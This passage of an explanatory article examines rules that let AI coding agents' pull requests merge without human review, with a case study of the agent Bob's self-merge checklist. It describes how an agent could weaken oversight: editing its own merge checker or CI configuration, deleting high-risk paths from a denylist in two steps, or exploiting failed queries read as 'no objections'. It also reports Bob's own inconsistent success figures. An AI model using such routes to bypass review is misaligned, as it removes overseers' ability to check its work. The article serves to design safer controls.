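# Automatic merge criteria for AI-written code: fixed checklists and model judgement for low-risk changes

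## Why some teams let AI-written changes merge without a human reviewer

Automatic merge criteria are rules that software uses to decide whether a proposed change to a program may enter the main codebase before a second person has read it. Several companies now apply them to code that AI agents write, usually only to changes they class as low-risk, such as a corrected help page or a new button colour. This breaks with the industry's long-standing habit of having another programmer read each change before it takes effect.

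### From an agent's edit to production

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands by itself, to change a dashboard's colours. The agent edits a stylesheet in a separate copy of the code and opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that stays apart from the main codebase until someone accepts it. Engineers at Meta call this a diff, a word that elsewhere means the list of changed lines. Opening the pull request starts the automated checks, or continuous integration (CI). These are tests, type checks, security scanners and linters, which look for suspicious or untidy code.

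Many teams also require an approval. On the code-hosting service GitHub, an administrator can turn on branch protection, which blocks a merge until the required reviewers have approved it and the required checks have passed. The team can also name code owners, who are responsible for particular files, and require their approval for any change to those files. Somebody then merges the pull request (at Meta, "lands" it), and the new colours become part of the main codebase, from which the company builds its releases.

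*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta releases new code in stages while engineers watch the logs for problems. If something breaks, engineers can roll back the running service to an earlier version, or revert the merged change, which undoes it in the code itself. They record production failures that are serious enough as incidents.

Software can merge a change, approve it, or both. GitHub has long offered automatic merge, which, according to its documentation page *Automatically merging a pull request*, happens only after all required reviews and checks have passed, so a human reviewer may well have read the change. Automatic approval removes the reviewer because software supplies the required approval, though a person may still press merge. The web-hosting company Vercel reports doing both in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge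 without human review*. Its agent approves low-risk pull requests, which satisfies branch protection, and merges them.

### The review bottleneck

Companies that drop the reviewer mostly do so because agents produce code faster than people can read it. Over one year at Meta, the amount of code in each diff that a person landed grew by 105.9%, and the number of diffs per developer per month grew by 51%. Adams and colleagues attribute over 80% of the growth in volume to AI agents. If the two growth rates describe the same changes, each developer's monthly code output roughly tripled. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and in some large groups thousands of diffs were waiting for review.

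*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged. By the end of the study, the volume of pull requests had reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown by a factor of only 1.5, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

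He and colleagues also separated reviews with a written comment from silent approvals. Commented reviews fell from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%, while silent approvals stayed near 50%. Nearly all of the decline was therefore in commented reviews, which leave some evidence that the reviewer read the change. The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month and handled the extra load by silently approving roughly twice as many changes as before.

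Reverts did not become more common, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They do not rule out slower damage, since revert counts miss undiscovered defects and code that has become harder to maintain. They advise other companies to decide in advance which pull requests can merge without human review. This is a good practical argument for written merge criteria, because a team with too few reviewers will leave some changes unread anyway, and a rule at least lets it choose which ones. In IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy*, Darren Meyer, a researcher at the security company Checkmarx, blames the decline on pressure from markets, managers and investors to ship faster.

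Vercel's engineers argue that mandatory review was "already theater". The repository behind the company's website, documentation and dashboards receives over 400 pull requests a week. Before the change, pull requests waited an average of 29 hours between being ready for review and merging. Reviewers approved over half of them without comment, and 18% in under five minutes.

The figures only partly support such a strong conclusion. A reviewer who reads a correct change closely can leave the same record as one who never opens it, and five minutes is enough time to review a two-line edit. Authors may also take more care when they expect someone to read their code. Adams and colleagues list this among the benefits of review, and counting comments would not detect it. Once review became optional at Vercel, 43% of low-risk pull requests still received one, so not all of its engineers treated review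 as worthless.

### What reviewers do besides finding defects

Vercel's engineers divide review into alignment, which is agreeing on what to build and how, and verification, which is confirming that the result works. They believe that most changes in a mature codebase need only verification, and that AI handles it well. Much of the case for keeping human reviewers concerns alignment and what people learn by doing it.

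In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), Agarwal, Miller and colleagues list four purposes that earlier research found for review beyond catching defects: transferring knowledge, training newcomers, keeping a team aware of its own code, and governance. Meta's engineers also rely on review to coordinate work across a very large shared repository. Adams and colleagues accept that automating review means engineers share less knowledge. They think the benefits outweigh this loss for now, because the diffs their system handles differ from the ones people usually review, but they warn that this may change as the system covers more.

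Reviewing a single colour change teaches an engineer very little, so almost nothing is lost by skipping it. But engineers who read none of the routine changes in a codebase will know it less well when they have to judge a dangerous one. Newcomers also start with small changes. LLVM, an open-source compiler project, tells new contributors to begin with small contributions that they can fully understand, and many of those would count as low-risk under a company's merge criteria.

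LLVM's maintainers adopted a "human in the loop" policy after a rise in poor AI-assisted submissions during 2025. According to the text quoted in Phoronix's *LLVM Adopts "Human In The Loop" Policy For AI/Tool-Assisted Contributions*, contributors must read and review all model-written code before asking anyone else to look at it, and they are accountable for it as its authors. The quoted text doesn't specify who must approve the merge. The Godot game engine has a stricter policy, according to Hackaday's *Godot’s New Contributing Policy Adds Barriers For AI Slop*. A human must review and approve every pull request before it merges, and autonomous agents may not contribute at all. Godot's volunteer reviewers found it demoralising to explain code to submitters who didn't want to learn and would never become maintainers.

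These reasons only partly apply to companies, because a company's reviewers mostly review code from colleagues who will still be there when it breaks, rather than from strangers, as open-source maintainers do. Vercel's engineers make a similar distinction in their system, which never automatically approves a pull request from a first-time contributor.

Agarwal and colleagues found that human review of agent-written code became more common in a sample of public GitHub projects. The share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards about 14% in early 2026, close to the steady rate for human-written ones. They caution that such comparisons depend on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work, and the comparison with human-written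 code reverses depending on whether that developer is treated as an independent reader or as the author.

A team short of reviewers can also accept fewer changes. *The Final Bottleneck*, a developer's essay from February 2026, grants that review now limits the pace of software work but holds that it "cannot really be automated". The essay argues that if a machine writes the code, a machine should review it at the same time, so whatever reaches a person has already passed machine review. Its example of limiting incoming changes is the open-source project Pi, which automatically closes pull requests unless they come from people the maintainers trust. A company that bought coding agents to raise its output will find it hard to accept fewer changes.

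### What AI laboratories report of their own practice

At OpenAI, three engineers, later seven, spent five months building an internal product with the company's coding agent, Codex, and wrote none of its roughly one million lines by hand. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that people on the team may review pull requests but don't have to, and that agents often merge their own. The team lets few conditions block a merge because it reasons that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive" when agents produce far more than people can attend to.

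Lopopolo calls the approach irresponsible for a team with low output, and he warns against assuming that an agent could carry a feature from prompt to merge in a repository without similar investment in structure and tools. His team spent every Friday cleaning up poor agent-written code until it handed that work to agents too, and he does not know how coherent the architecture will remain over several years. The product's users were hundreds of OpenAI staff and some outside testers, so a bad merge mostly inconvenienced colleagues, whereas mistakes in a payment system would be much harder to correct.

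Anthropic's statements are harder to reconcile. When the company launched an automated reviewer in March 2026, it reported that code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and that many pull requests got only a skim. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* also said that the tool would not approve pull requests, because approval was "still a human call". In June, Fortune (2026) reported that a human still approved changes after a team of Claude instances had reviewed them.

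Anthropic reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code", according to *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* by Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer. Claude reviews and merges some of the rest. The company logs the reasons for each approval, and people check a sample weighted towards riskier changes. Some entire codebases still require human approval. Anthropic's guidance for customers, *AI in the PR review loop*, is stricter than its own practice. It does not treat an AI reviewer's findings as approval and requires a code owner to sign off.

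It is unclear how much of Anthropic's code is merged without a person reading it. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, reports that Claude Tag, an agent that staff use through Slack, merges 65% of the Claude Code team's product engineering pull requests, though a person may have approved them first. Willison notes that the team still reviews critical changes by hand and relies increasingly on automated review for the product's "outer layers". Both laboratories sell coding agents, and neither account gives a failure rate for changes that no person read.

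### Two errors and three ways of deciding

Teams merged some changes without human review well before language models wrote code. Bots such as Dependabot open a pull request when one of a program's libraries has a new version, and some teams let these merge once the tests pass. Large companies also run codemods, programs that make one mechanical edit, such as renaming a function, across many files. Because a deterministic codemod fully specifies its edit in advance, Meta's engineers vet it once and then accept its diffs without reviewing each one. A language model's edit may vary from one file to the next, so Meta requires a separate check of every model-generated diff.

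A team's rule can misclassify a harmless change as high-risk (a false high), which causes an unnecessary review and a delay, or a risky change as low-risk (a false low), which then ships without human review. Vercel's engineers therefore tune their system to prefer false highs.

A rough calculation shows how far apart the two costs can be. Let *p* be the probability that a change is harmful, *q* the probability that a reviewer would catch the harm, *H* the cost of the harm in production, and *c* the cost of a review, delay included. Judged only as protection against harm, a review is worth having when

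*p* × *q* × *H* > *c*.

In an invented example, a review takes half an hour, a harmful change takes 100 hours to put right, and reviewers catch half of the harmful changes. Reviewing every change then saves time overall when more than 1 in 100 is harmful. If a harmful change instead takes 10,000 hours to put right, as it might in code that handles payments, review saves time when more than 1 in 10,000 is harmful.

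Much of the disagreement is about the size of these quantities. Vercel's engineers infer from the many silent approvals that *q* is small. Lopopolo argues that *H* is small and *c* is large for his team. The formula leaves out what reviewers learn from reading the code, which would count in favour of review.

Changes wrongly rated high-risk are also easier to notice than changes wrongly rated low-risk. A high rating holds up the developer, who then has reason to complain, and Vercel's engineers can dispute a rating by clicking a link. Nobody has a reason to look at a change wrongly rated low-risk until something breaks. A team that adjusts its rule only in response to complaints will therefore tend to let more and more changes merge without review.

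Teams sort changes in three ways, often in combination:

- **Fixed checklist.** Ordinary code computes a set of conditions, all of which must hold. At Vercel, a pull request that changes 100 or more files always goes to a human, and so does one that touches files with designated code owners. The same change always gets the same answer, which a developer can work out beforehand. The weakness, as Adams and colleagues point out, is that checks on file paths and thresholds cannot determine what the code does.
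- **Risk score.** A statistical model, fitted to past changes, estimates how likely a new one is to cause harm. Meta's Diff Risk Score ranks diffs mainly by their chance of causing a production incident, and each organisation within the company picks a cut-off, such as the safest 5%.
- **Model judgement.** A language model reads the change and returns a risk class or a verdict. Vercel's system sends the title, description and changed lines to Google's Gemini, which returns HIGH or LOW with supporting quotations from the code. A model can recognise that a very large edit only deletes unused code, where a size limit would stop it. It can also misread a change, and anyone who writes the text of a pull request can try to mislead it.

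## A complete checklist, condition by condition

Bob is an AI agent that writes code and opens pull requests. In March 2026, it began merging some of them itself under a fixed checklist. According to Bob's website, the developer Erik Bjäreholt created the agent with gptme, his framework for building AI agents. Two posts on the website describe the checklist in enough detail to reconstruct it: *Earning Merge Authority* (Bob, 2026), dated 10 March, and *Autonomous PR Management* (Bob, 2026), dated 16 March. Bob wrote both posts, so the description and the results are self-reported.

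Bjäreholt was the only person reviewing Bob's pull requests, and many of the agent's sessions ended because every remaining task was waiting for him. On 6 March, Bob asked for authority to merge documentation, tests and fixes to the CI configuration. It argued that mistakes in such changes do little damage and are easy to revert, and that a human reviewer adds little to what automated checks find. Bob reports that Bjäreholt replied "Continue." The authority covers only Bob's workspace, a repository that holds the agent's notes, task lists, scripts and instructions. Changes to gptme and other shared projects still need a person.

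### The rule

Taken together, the two posts give this rule:

```
function may_merge(pull_request):
    for each condition in [
        the repository is Bob's own workspace,
        the author is Bob,
        the pull request is not a draft,
        every automated check is green,
        the AI review has finished and left no open threads,
        every changed file is in an allowed category,
        no changed file is on the sensitive list
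    ]:
        if the condition is false or in doubt:
            return "not eligible"
    return "eligible"
```

A draft is a pull request that its author has marked as unfinished. The AI review comes from Greptile, which comments on particular lines of code. Each comment opens a thread, which stays open until somebody marks it as resolved. "Green" includes checks that GitHub reports as skipped or neutral, so not every check has to pass.

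Every ten minutes, a script applies the rule to Bob's open pull requests, merges the eligible ones and leaves the rest for Bjäreholt. It logs the files, check results and review state for each merge so that he can look through them afterwards.

A change that fails any condition goes to a human, however well it does on the others. Excellent test results cannot make up for a change to a dangerous file, as they could under a points system. A team can add a condition without recalculating the others, because an extra condition can only reduce the number of changes that merge automatically. A change also goes to a human if there is doubt about whether it meets a condition. For example, a human sees any file of a kind that nobody anticipated, because it fits no allowed category.

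The repository and author conditions limit where the authority applies. Bob can't use the rule to merge into gptme, and a stranger's pull request to Bob's workspace does not qualify. But the author condition only identifies an account. In *Singularity %* (Bob, 2026), a post about the agent's share of gptme's commits, Bob notes that fixes suggested by Greptile and work by parallel AI agents also appear under Bob's name.

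### Two changes under the rule

Bob's worked example is pull request 421, titled "add per-repo open PR limits". It changed three files:

- `scripts/github/pr-queue-health.py` is a script that Bob uses to manage its work, and the checker classed it as internal tooling.
- `tests/github/test_pr_queue_health.py` contains tests for that script and counted as a test.
- `tasks/pr-merge-automation.md` is a note about one of Bob's tasks and counted as task metadata.

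The rule of 16 March allows all three categories. The repository and author also qualified, and the automated checks passed, although the post gives five checks in one place and seven in another. Greptile's first review had raised two minor points. Bob changed the code and asked for another review, which found nothing further. The script merged the pull request about 45 minutes after the first push.

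Suppose Bob's next pull request edits the same script and tests, and also adds one line to `.github/workflows/tests.yml`, a file that tells GitHub which tests to run. The checks are green and Greptile reports no problems. But the workflow file is CI configuration, which the rule of 16 March reserves for a human, so the whole pull request is "not eligible" and waits for Bjäreholt. If the extra line is harmless, the refusal is a false high. Bob could have predicted the refusal from the file names alone. He could then have put the line in a separate pull request, which would have let the script and its tests merge immediately.

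### What changed in six days

Under the version of 10 March, the checker would have refused both pull requests because of the script, which fitted none of the permitted categories. The workflow file, on the other hand, would have been acceptable. The post of 16 March doesn't mention an earlier version, but the two differ considerably:

| Kind of change | Who may merge it, 10 March | Who may merge it, 16 March |
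|---|---|---|
| Tests | Bob | Bob |
| Ordinary documentation | Bob | Bob |
| CI configuration | Bob | Human |
| Blog posts | Bob | Human |
| `ABOUT.md` and `ARCHITECTURE.md` | Bob, by the published file patterns | Human |
| Internal scripts and packages | Human | Bob |
| `CLAUDE.md` (the agent's operating instructions) and secrets | Human | Human |
| Anything in another repository | Human | Human |

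Bob's stated reason for reserving CI configuration is that it affects every future session. Reserving it also protects the merge rule itself. While the agent could merge changes to the CI configuration, it could have merged one that satisfied the rule but removed a test from the automated checks. The condition that all checks are green would then have been easier for every later pull request to meet.

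Blog posts were also a poor fit, because a revert does not reach people who have already read a mistaken post. Bob had argued that the changes it wanted to merge were easy to revert. `ABOUT.md` and `ARCHITECTURE.md` were grouped with `CLAUDE.md` as what Bob calls "spec-like docs", which shape the agent's later behaviour. All three are documentation by file type, but of the three, the list of sensitive paths published on 10 March named only `CLAUDE.md`.

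Allowing changes to internal tooling substantially widened the range of permitted changes. Bob's original request stressed that they would contain no production code. Bob depends on the workspace scripts, although nobody outside the project does, and one of them performs the merges.

The extension may also let Bob edit the checker and merge the edit under the checker's own approval, the same loop that CI configuration had allowed. The checker's file, `scripts/github/self-merge-check.py`, is in the same directory as the script that passed as internal tooling in pull request 421, so the edit would qualify if the directory determines the category. Neither post says whether the checker has special protection. The written policy is a Markdown file in the workspace, and Markdown files can also be self-merged unless they count as spec-like.

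Adding both files to the sensitive list would close the gap, as long as the list can't be changed in the same way. Keeping the restriction outside the repository is safer. Paper-Run's *Self-Merge PR Policy*, which governs a team of engineers, relies on GitHub's settings. Approved engineers may merge without a review, but GitHub still requires a code owner's approval for protected paths. Editing a script in that repository doesn't change those settings.

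### A bug that blocked good changes

For a time, Bob's checker refused every pull request that Greptile had reviewed again after finding problems, even when the new review was clean. Bob would push a fix and request another review, but the old threads stayed open. The checker counted every open thread on the pull request, including those about code that Bob had since corrected.

The fix took ten lines. The checker now looks up the time of Greptile's latest review and ignores older threads. Bob wrote five tests for this part of the rule. One checks that old threads no longer block a change after a clean review, and another checks that new threads still block it.

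Bob compares the two possible errors. If the checker wrongly refuses a change, Bjäreholt has to click a button, but the harm from an unwanted merge is "harder to measure". *A Warning That Doesn't Block Is a Bug* (2026) makes the same argument about software that scans code for leaked passwords: blocking a legitimate change wastes minutes, while letting a leak through can ruin a reputation. In terms of the earlier calculation, a wrong refusal adds roughly one review, *c*, while a wrong merge risks the harm, *H*.

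A refusal can do more harm than adding an extra click if it stops a team from repairing the system that issued it. Rig-research's *Postmortem* (2026) describes an automated pipeline for AI-written changes that three bugs halted for about six hours. The pull request with the fix could not go through the broken pipeline, so an operator finally merged it with administrator rights. A rule that refuses merges in uncertain cases therefore needs a way for a person to overrule it.

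Somebody usually complains about a wrong refusal, but nobody did here. The author was an agent, and the checker returned "not eligible" without mentioning the old threads, so the result looked like any other refusal. Bob found the bug only by looking for it, and now advises other developers to log the reason along with each failure.

The repair also made the rule slightly more permissive. Suppose Greptile finds two faults, Bob fixes one, and the second review omits the other. The old checker would have blocked the change because of the open thread, but the new one ignores that thread. The code printed in the post has another possible gap: it compares the threads with the latest review but does not compare that review with the latest commit. Unless another part of the checker makes that comparison, Bob could add code after a clean review and merge it without further review. Frostyard's *auto-merger*,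 a merging tool that uses no AI, guards against this in pull requests that address reported issues by requiring an approving comment newer than the last commit.

The day after pull request 421 merged, the monitoring script that performs Bob's merges made the more dangerous kind of error in another of its jobs. Before requesting a review from Greptile, the script was supposed to check whether it had already requested one. *How I Debugged My Own Spam* (Bob, 2026) explains that GitHub sometimes rejected this check because the script had sent too many queries. The script treated the missing answer as zero earlier requests and posted another request comment. One pull request collected 34 of these comments in four hours, and another collected 11 in 19 minutes. Bob changed the fallback value from 0 to 99, so the script now treats a failed query as many earlier requests and does not post another.

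In a later incident, two of Bob's sessions checked the same pull request at almost the same moment, and both requested a review because neither could yet see the other's request. Another incident combined a similar collision with the original mistake, which also existed in a different part of the code. *Three Race Conditions and an Elegant Insight* (Bob, 2026) also describes a separate script that requested reviews without going through the corrected guard. The only damage was some unwanted comments. But if the merge checker had also treated a missing answer as zero, a failed query for open threads would have looked like a review with no objections, and the change could have merged. *A Warning That Doesn't Block Is a Bug* therefore recommends requiring positive evidence that a check ran. For example, a scanner should have to report "0 findings", so that an empty result counts as a failure.

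### What a fixed rule offers

Bob's rule gives a predictable answer once the checks and the review have finished, so authors can write their changes to pass. *Classification is fully algorithmic*, a guide from the software consultancy VirtusLab, adds that people who disagree with a verdict can argue about the rule, which the team can amend for everyone, rather than about who reviewed the change. The guide offers reasoning and advice rather than measurements, but this point does not depend on measurements.

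The rule can also be tested like ordinary software. Bob could describe the case of the old threads exactly, write a test for it and confirm that the repaired checker gave the right answer. If a later edit brings the bug back, the test will fail. Such tests are much less conclusive for a language model's verdict, which may change between runs or with a small difference in wording.

When a fixed rule refuses a merge, it can report exactly which condition failed. In the invented example, the message could name the workflow file and its category. But a team still has to program the rule to report this, as the bug with the old threads shows.

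The checker costs almost nothing to run. It makes a few queries to GitHub and compares file names with patterns, and Bob reports that eligible changes merge without starting a language-model session. This cost excludes Greptile's review, which every change needs first.

Claims written in the change also have no effect on the fixed conditions. A comparison of file paths gives the same result whether or not a comment says that the edit is urgent or that Bjäreholt has approved it. Greptile does read the text and might be misled, but the rule lets it only object. If a misleading comment gets past Greptile, a change that touches `CLAUDE.md` or a file outside the permitted categories still fails the fixed conditions. This limit would not exist if a model's approval were sufficient.

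### Facts about a change and what the change does

Five of Bob's seven conditions give the same result for a harmless and a harmful edit to the same file, because the repository, author, draft status, file category and sensitive list don't depend on what the new lines contain. Other checkers compute more facts of a similar kind. For example, the source file *auto merge.rs*, published on docs.rs, counts the changed files, added and removed lines, and renamed files, and checks whether the change touches configuration or database migrations. These facts help estimate how much damage a change could do, but they don't show whether it is correct.

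For example, judging by its title, pull request 421 limited how many pull requests Bob could leave open in each repository, which makes it a control on the agent's own output. If Bob had edited the same three files to raise a limit to a thousand, the five conditions would have given the same results. The tests might have passed too, because Bob edited them in the same pull request.

Bob's "lesson updates" category has the same problem. Lessons are notes that guide the agent's behaviour, and the post describes the permitted updates as corrected keywords, removed duplicates and repaired formatting. These describe what an edit does, but a lesson file's path does not show whether an edit fixed its formatting or reversed its advice. Bjäreholt reviews `CLAUDE.md` because it governs Bob's later sessions, and lessons can influence those sessions too.

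The automated checks and Greptile must therefore catch any bad edit to a permitted file. Automated checks miss many bugs. *Twelve Server Bugs in One Day* (Bob, 2026) reports twelve in gptme's server, some of them security vulnerabilities, that no test suite had found. Greptile examines the changed code, and Bob credits it with finding unhandled errors, missing tests and faulty logic. So the checklist already relies on a model to judge whether the edit itself is sound, which its fixed conditions cannot establish.

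Bob acknowledges that Greptile will not notice when a design is wrong for the product, and says it chose the permitted categories to avoid such questions. This is convincing for a corrected test or a tidied task list, but less so for internal tooling, where the number of pull requests an agent may leave open is a design decision. In another post, *Automated Code Review Workflow for Autonomous Agents*, Bob recommends treating automated review as "a first pass, not a final approval", but nobody makes a second pass before a change is self-merged.

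### Reported results

The post of 10 March reports that the share of Bob's sessions blocked by pending reviews fell from 50% to 20% and that no merge needed a revert. Bob enabled the rule that day. The figures cover ten sessions, and the agent runs eight to twelve sessions a day, so the observation lasted about a day.

If both percentages refer to ten sessions, the number of blocked sessions fell from five to two. If the rule had made no difference and the seven blocked sessions were spread at random across all twenty, at least five would still fall in the earlier ten about 17% of the time. The real uncertainty is greater because sessions on the same day share one queue of pull requests, so if Bjäreholt clears several in the morning, all the later sessions that day benefit.

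Bob had introduced another remedy a few days earlier. *When Your Agent Creates PRs Faster Than You Can Review Them* (Bob, 2026), dated 4 March, describes a tool that ranks open pull requests by how quickly a person could review them, so that Bjäreholt could deal with the easy ones first. The previous 20 sessions had included 15 that were blocked, and Bob expected the tool to cut the rate to perhaps 50%. This tool may have contributed to the later improvement.

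The starting point is also uncertain. On 10 March, Bob put the blocked rate for February at 40% to 85%, but *From 15 PRs to 108* (Bob, 2026) had put it at 20% on 27 February. *Q1 2026* (Bob, 2026), a quarterly review dated 16 March, gives 15% for the whole period since January, which is hard to reconcile with the higher figures for February. The review also counts 916 merged pull requests in 74 days, while the post about the merge rule, published the same day, says Bob submits 20 to 40 a month. The agent may have counted different things under the same names, but the posts don't explain the discrepancies, and no independent source confirms any of the numbers.

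Even a reliable fall in the blocked rate would not show that the rule had improved Bob's work, because an agent can lower the rate by choosing more tasks that it is allowed to merge. Bjäreholt's related concern, which he called the "ants" problem, was that self-merging may encourage many small pull requests in place of one that matters. Bob said it would audit its self-merge rate every month to watch for this.

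One day without reverts is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would have reason to revert a lesson with bad advice until it had affected later sessions. In May, *86%* (Bob, 2026) reported that Bjäreholt reviewed most of Bob's pull requests and that Bob still shipped bugs, but it gave no separate failure rate for changes Bob had merged under the rule.

Bob had hoped to extend self-merging to test-only changes in gptme. gptme's *PR lifecycle* (2026), which describes the project's practice in late July, has no rule allowing this. Maintainers use their own judgement to decide what to merge, and GitHub enforces no branch protection on the main branch. Small changes with passing checks still moved quickly, and half of the last 50 merged pull requests had gone in within about 2.3 hours.

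## File areas and size limits

Bob's checklist sorts changed files into categories and includes a list of sensitive ones, but it sets no limit on size. Other teams use similar lists, and several also cap the number of lines or files in a change. Ordinary code can check both conditions almost instantly. They are proxies for how much harm the change could do, which is much harder to compute.

### How path patterns match files

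A path is a file's location in the repository, such as `docs/setup/install.md`. Instead of listing every file, teams write patterns in which an asterisk stands for any run of characters. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, a tool that runs coding agents as automated jobs, a single asterisk matches anything up to the next slash, while a double asterisk also matches any number of subdirectories, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*.

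| Pattern | A file it matches | A file it doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| `*.json` | `package.json` | `web/package.json` |
| `**/package.json` | `web/package.json` | `web/package-lock.json` |
| `docs/**` | `docs/setup/install.md` | `README.md` |
| `.github/workflows/*.yml` | `.github/workflows/tests.yml` | `.github/workflows/release.yaml` |

A list of protected files can easily miss some. GitHub runs workflow files ending in either `.yml` or `.yaml`, so a pattern that covers only `.yml` leaves `release.yaml` unprotected. The same filename can also match different files in the permitted and protected lists. When a team permits `go.mod`, the tool accepts only the copy in the repository's top-level directory, but its built-in protection covers `go.mod` in any directory.

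### Listing the dangerous files or the permitted ones

Mirage, a company that has published its merge rules, keeps a denylist of high-risk paths and treats every other path as low-risk. A team using GitHub Agentic Workflows can do the reverse by listing the permitted files in the `allowed-files` setting. The tool then blocks any change that touches another file.

GitHub's tool also runs a second check, whether or not the team has named any files. By default, this check blocks changes to dependency manifests (which determine the outside libraries a program installs), instruction files for agents, such as `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`, and repository settings under `.github/`. A team can turn this protection off, exempt single files, or have the tool open an issue so that a person can apply or reject the change. A change must pass both checks, so naming a protected file in `allowed-files` is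 not enough to allow changes to it.

Suppose an agent adds `src/sharing/public_links.py`, which lets anyone with a link open a customer's document. The team didn't have such a feature in mind when it wrote its rules. The table shows what happens to this file and three others.

| New file | A denylist that covers none of these files | GitHub's default protection alone | GitHub with only `docs/**` permitted |
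|---|---|---|---|
| `docs/setup.md` | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| `src/sharing/public_links.py` | Passes | Passes | Refused |
| `.newagent/rules.txt` | Passes | Refused | Refused |
| `docs/package.json` | Passes | Refused | Refused |

Mirage's design treats the sharing feature as low-risk because nobody listed it. GitHub's default protection is also a denylist, so it lets the feature through too, and only the allowlist stops it. The default protection does cover `.newagent/`, because it includes every top-level directory whose name begins with a dot. Coding tools often keep their settings in such directories, so the pattern will also cover the settings of future tools that do the same.

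A gap in GitHub's settings also has different consequences from a gap in Mirage's list. GitHub's settings limit what an agent may propose, and the pull request opens as a draft by default, so somebody still has to mark it as ready and merge it. Mirage's list helps decide whether a change needs a human reviewer, so a gap there could let a change through without human review.

Both kinds of list go out of date as the codebase grows. A missing allowlist entry causes a false high, which the team will probably fix once an author complains, but a missing denylist entry causes a false low, which is much harder to notice. GitHub has expanded its own defaults over time. In what appears to be an older edition of the same page, GitHub did not yet protect README files or dot-directories in general. It protected the CODEOWNERS file, which names the code owners, only in the `.github/` directory, although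 the file also works at the top of the repository and in `docs/`. The current list protects it by name, wherever it is.

With an allowlist, a person has to approve changes to each new part of the product until someone adds it to the list. A team that tires of this may permit `src/**`, which would let the sharing feature through again. A denylist is more practical when the dangerous code is confined to a few stable places. Bob's rule uses both lists, which seems better for merging because a dangerous file gets through only if both lists are wrong about it.

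### Why a path is only a proxy for effect

Mirage lists one file for tenant boundaries, the code that stops one customer of a shared service from seeing another's data. If an engineer moves that code into a new file, a person reviews the move because it deletes lines from the listed file. But unless someone also updates the list, every later edit to the moved code counts as low-risk.

A change can also break the boundary without touching the code that enforces it. A new report page that queries the database directly, without calling the tenant check, may show every customer's records even though the listed file hasn't changed. A team can make its automated checks fail when a listed path no longer matches any file. This would catch a renamed file, but not the new report page or a listed file with half its contents gone.

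Agents read ordinary documentation as well as instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md`, so documentation changes, the usual example of harmless changes, can affect what agents do. GitHub protects `README.md`, `CONTRIBUTING.md` and similar files because agents often load them as context. An agent might follow a README instruction to skip a slow test every time it worked in the repository, whereas most people would use their judgement.

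File types are no safer as a guide. WordPress VIP, a hosting service for WordPress websites, automatically approves pull requests that contain only certain kinds of file. Its *Auto approvals* page lists stylesheets, images, fonts, and `.csv`, `.ini`, `.json` and compressed `.gz` files, on the grounds that they contain no PHP or JavaScript code. The page was first published in 2021, before coding agents were common.

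Whether a data file is harmless depends on what reads it. A `.csv` file might hold sample data for a manual or the prices that an online shop charges. `package.json` would qualify for approval if only its extension counted, but GitHub protects it because it can bring new outside code into the program. Customer.io, a messaging company, groups configuration files with documentation as "routine changes" in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*. That grouping is reasonable for an editor's spelling list, but much less so for a file that sets how many requests a server accepts.

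### Rules that protect themselves

Mirage also requires human review for any change to its merge rules. Otherwise, an agent could get around a denylist in two steps. Its first pull request would delete the line `src/auth/**` from the list of high-risk paths. The existing rule would count this as low-risk because it is a one-line edit to a text file. The second pull request could then change the login code, which would no longer be on the list.

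An agent can do this without malicious intent. If someone asks it to find out why a pull request is stuck, and the cause is the list of high-risk paths, deleting a line from the list does fix the problem. Bob's checklist may have the same gap.

The checker must also read its rules from the main codebase. If it reads them from the pull request's copy, a pull request can loosen a rule and pass under the looser version. The same applies to everything else the decision depends on, including the checker's code, the CODEOWNERS file and the configuration of the automated checks.

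In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the agent records its changes in an output file instead of opening the pull request. A separate job with its own permissions then reads the file and applies the changes. The agent can't override the team's setting for draft pull requests. If the setting for protected files contains an unrecognised value, the tool blocks the change, which avoids the kind of mistake Bob's script made when it treated a failed query as zero. Changing workflow files requires a further permission, which an automated job's ordinary access token can't have.

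Ona, which sells tools for running coding agents, relies on management approval to protect its rules. Its platform team owns the software that classifies changes, but any change to the criteria, the evaluation logic or the AI reviewer's instructions needs explicit approval from the head of product design and engineering (Stark, 2026, *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*). This requirement covers parts of the system that a list of file paths could easily miss, such as the reviewer's instructions. It works only if nobody can make these changes without approval, so a technical restriction is still useful.

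### Agents that change code and infrastructure together

CI configuration needs protection because a pull request that edits the workflow can weaken the test it has to pass. A passing result is then not independent evidence that the change works. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, call this a "circular verification failure" and measure how often such changes merge without review.

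The study covered 26,999 merged pull requests from June and July 2025, all from public GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. The AIDev v5 dataset supplied 21,855 written by agents, and the MOSAIC-3M dataset supplied 2,570 written by agents and 2,574 by people. A program classified every changed file by its path as application code, infrastructure, tests or maintenance. Infrastructure included CI workflows, container settings and templates for setting up servers.

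About 4.5% of the agents' pull requests changed application code and infrastructure together, compared with 3.3% of the human ones. Of these mixed changes, 77% in AIDev and 72% in MOSAIC-3M touched CI workflows.

Mixed changes tend to be larger, so comparing them with all other changes would confuse the effect of infrastructure with the effect of size. Soualhi and Suleiman therefore paired each mixed change with one that touched application code but no infrastructure. Both changes in a pair came from the same agent, used the same kind of programming language, affected the same kind of code and contained a similar number of application files. Either both included tests or neither did. The table gives the share of changes that merged without a comment or review from anyone except the author.

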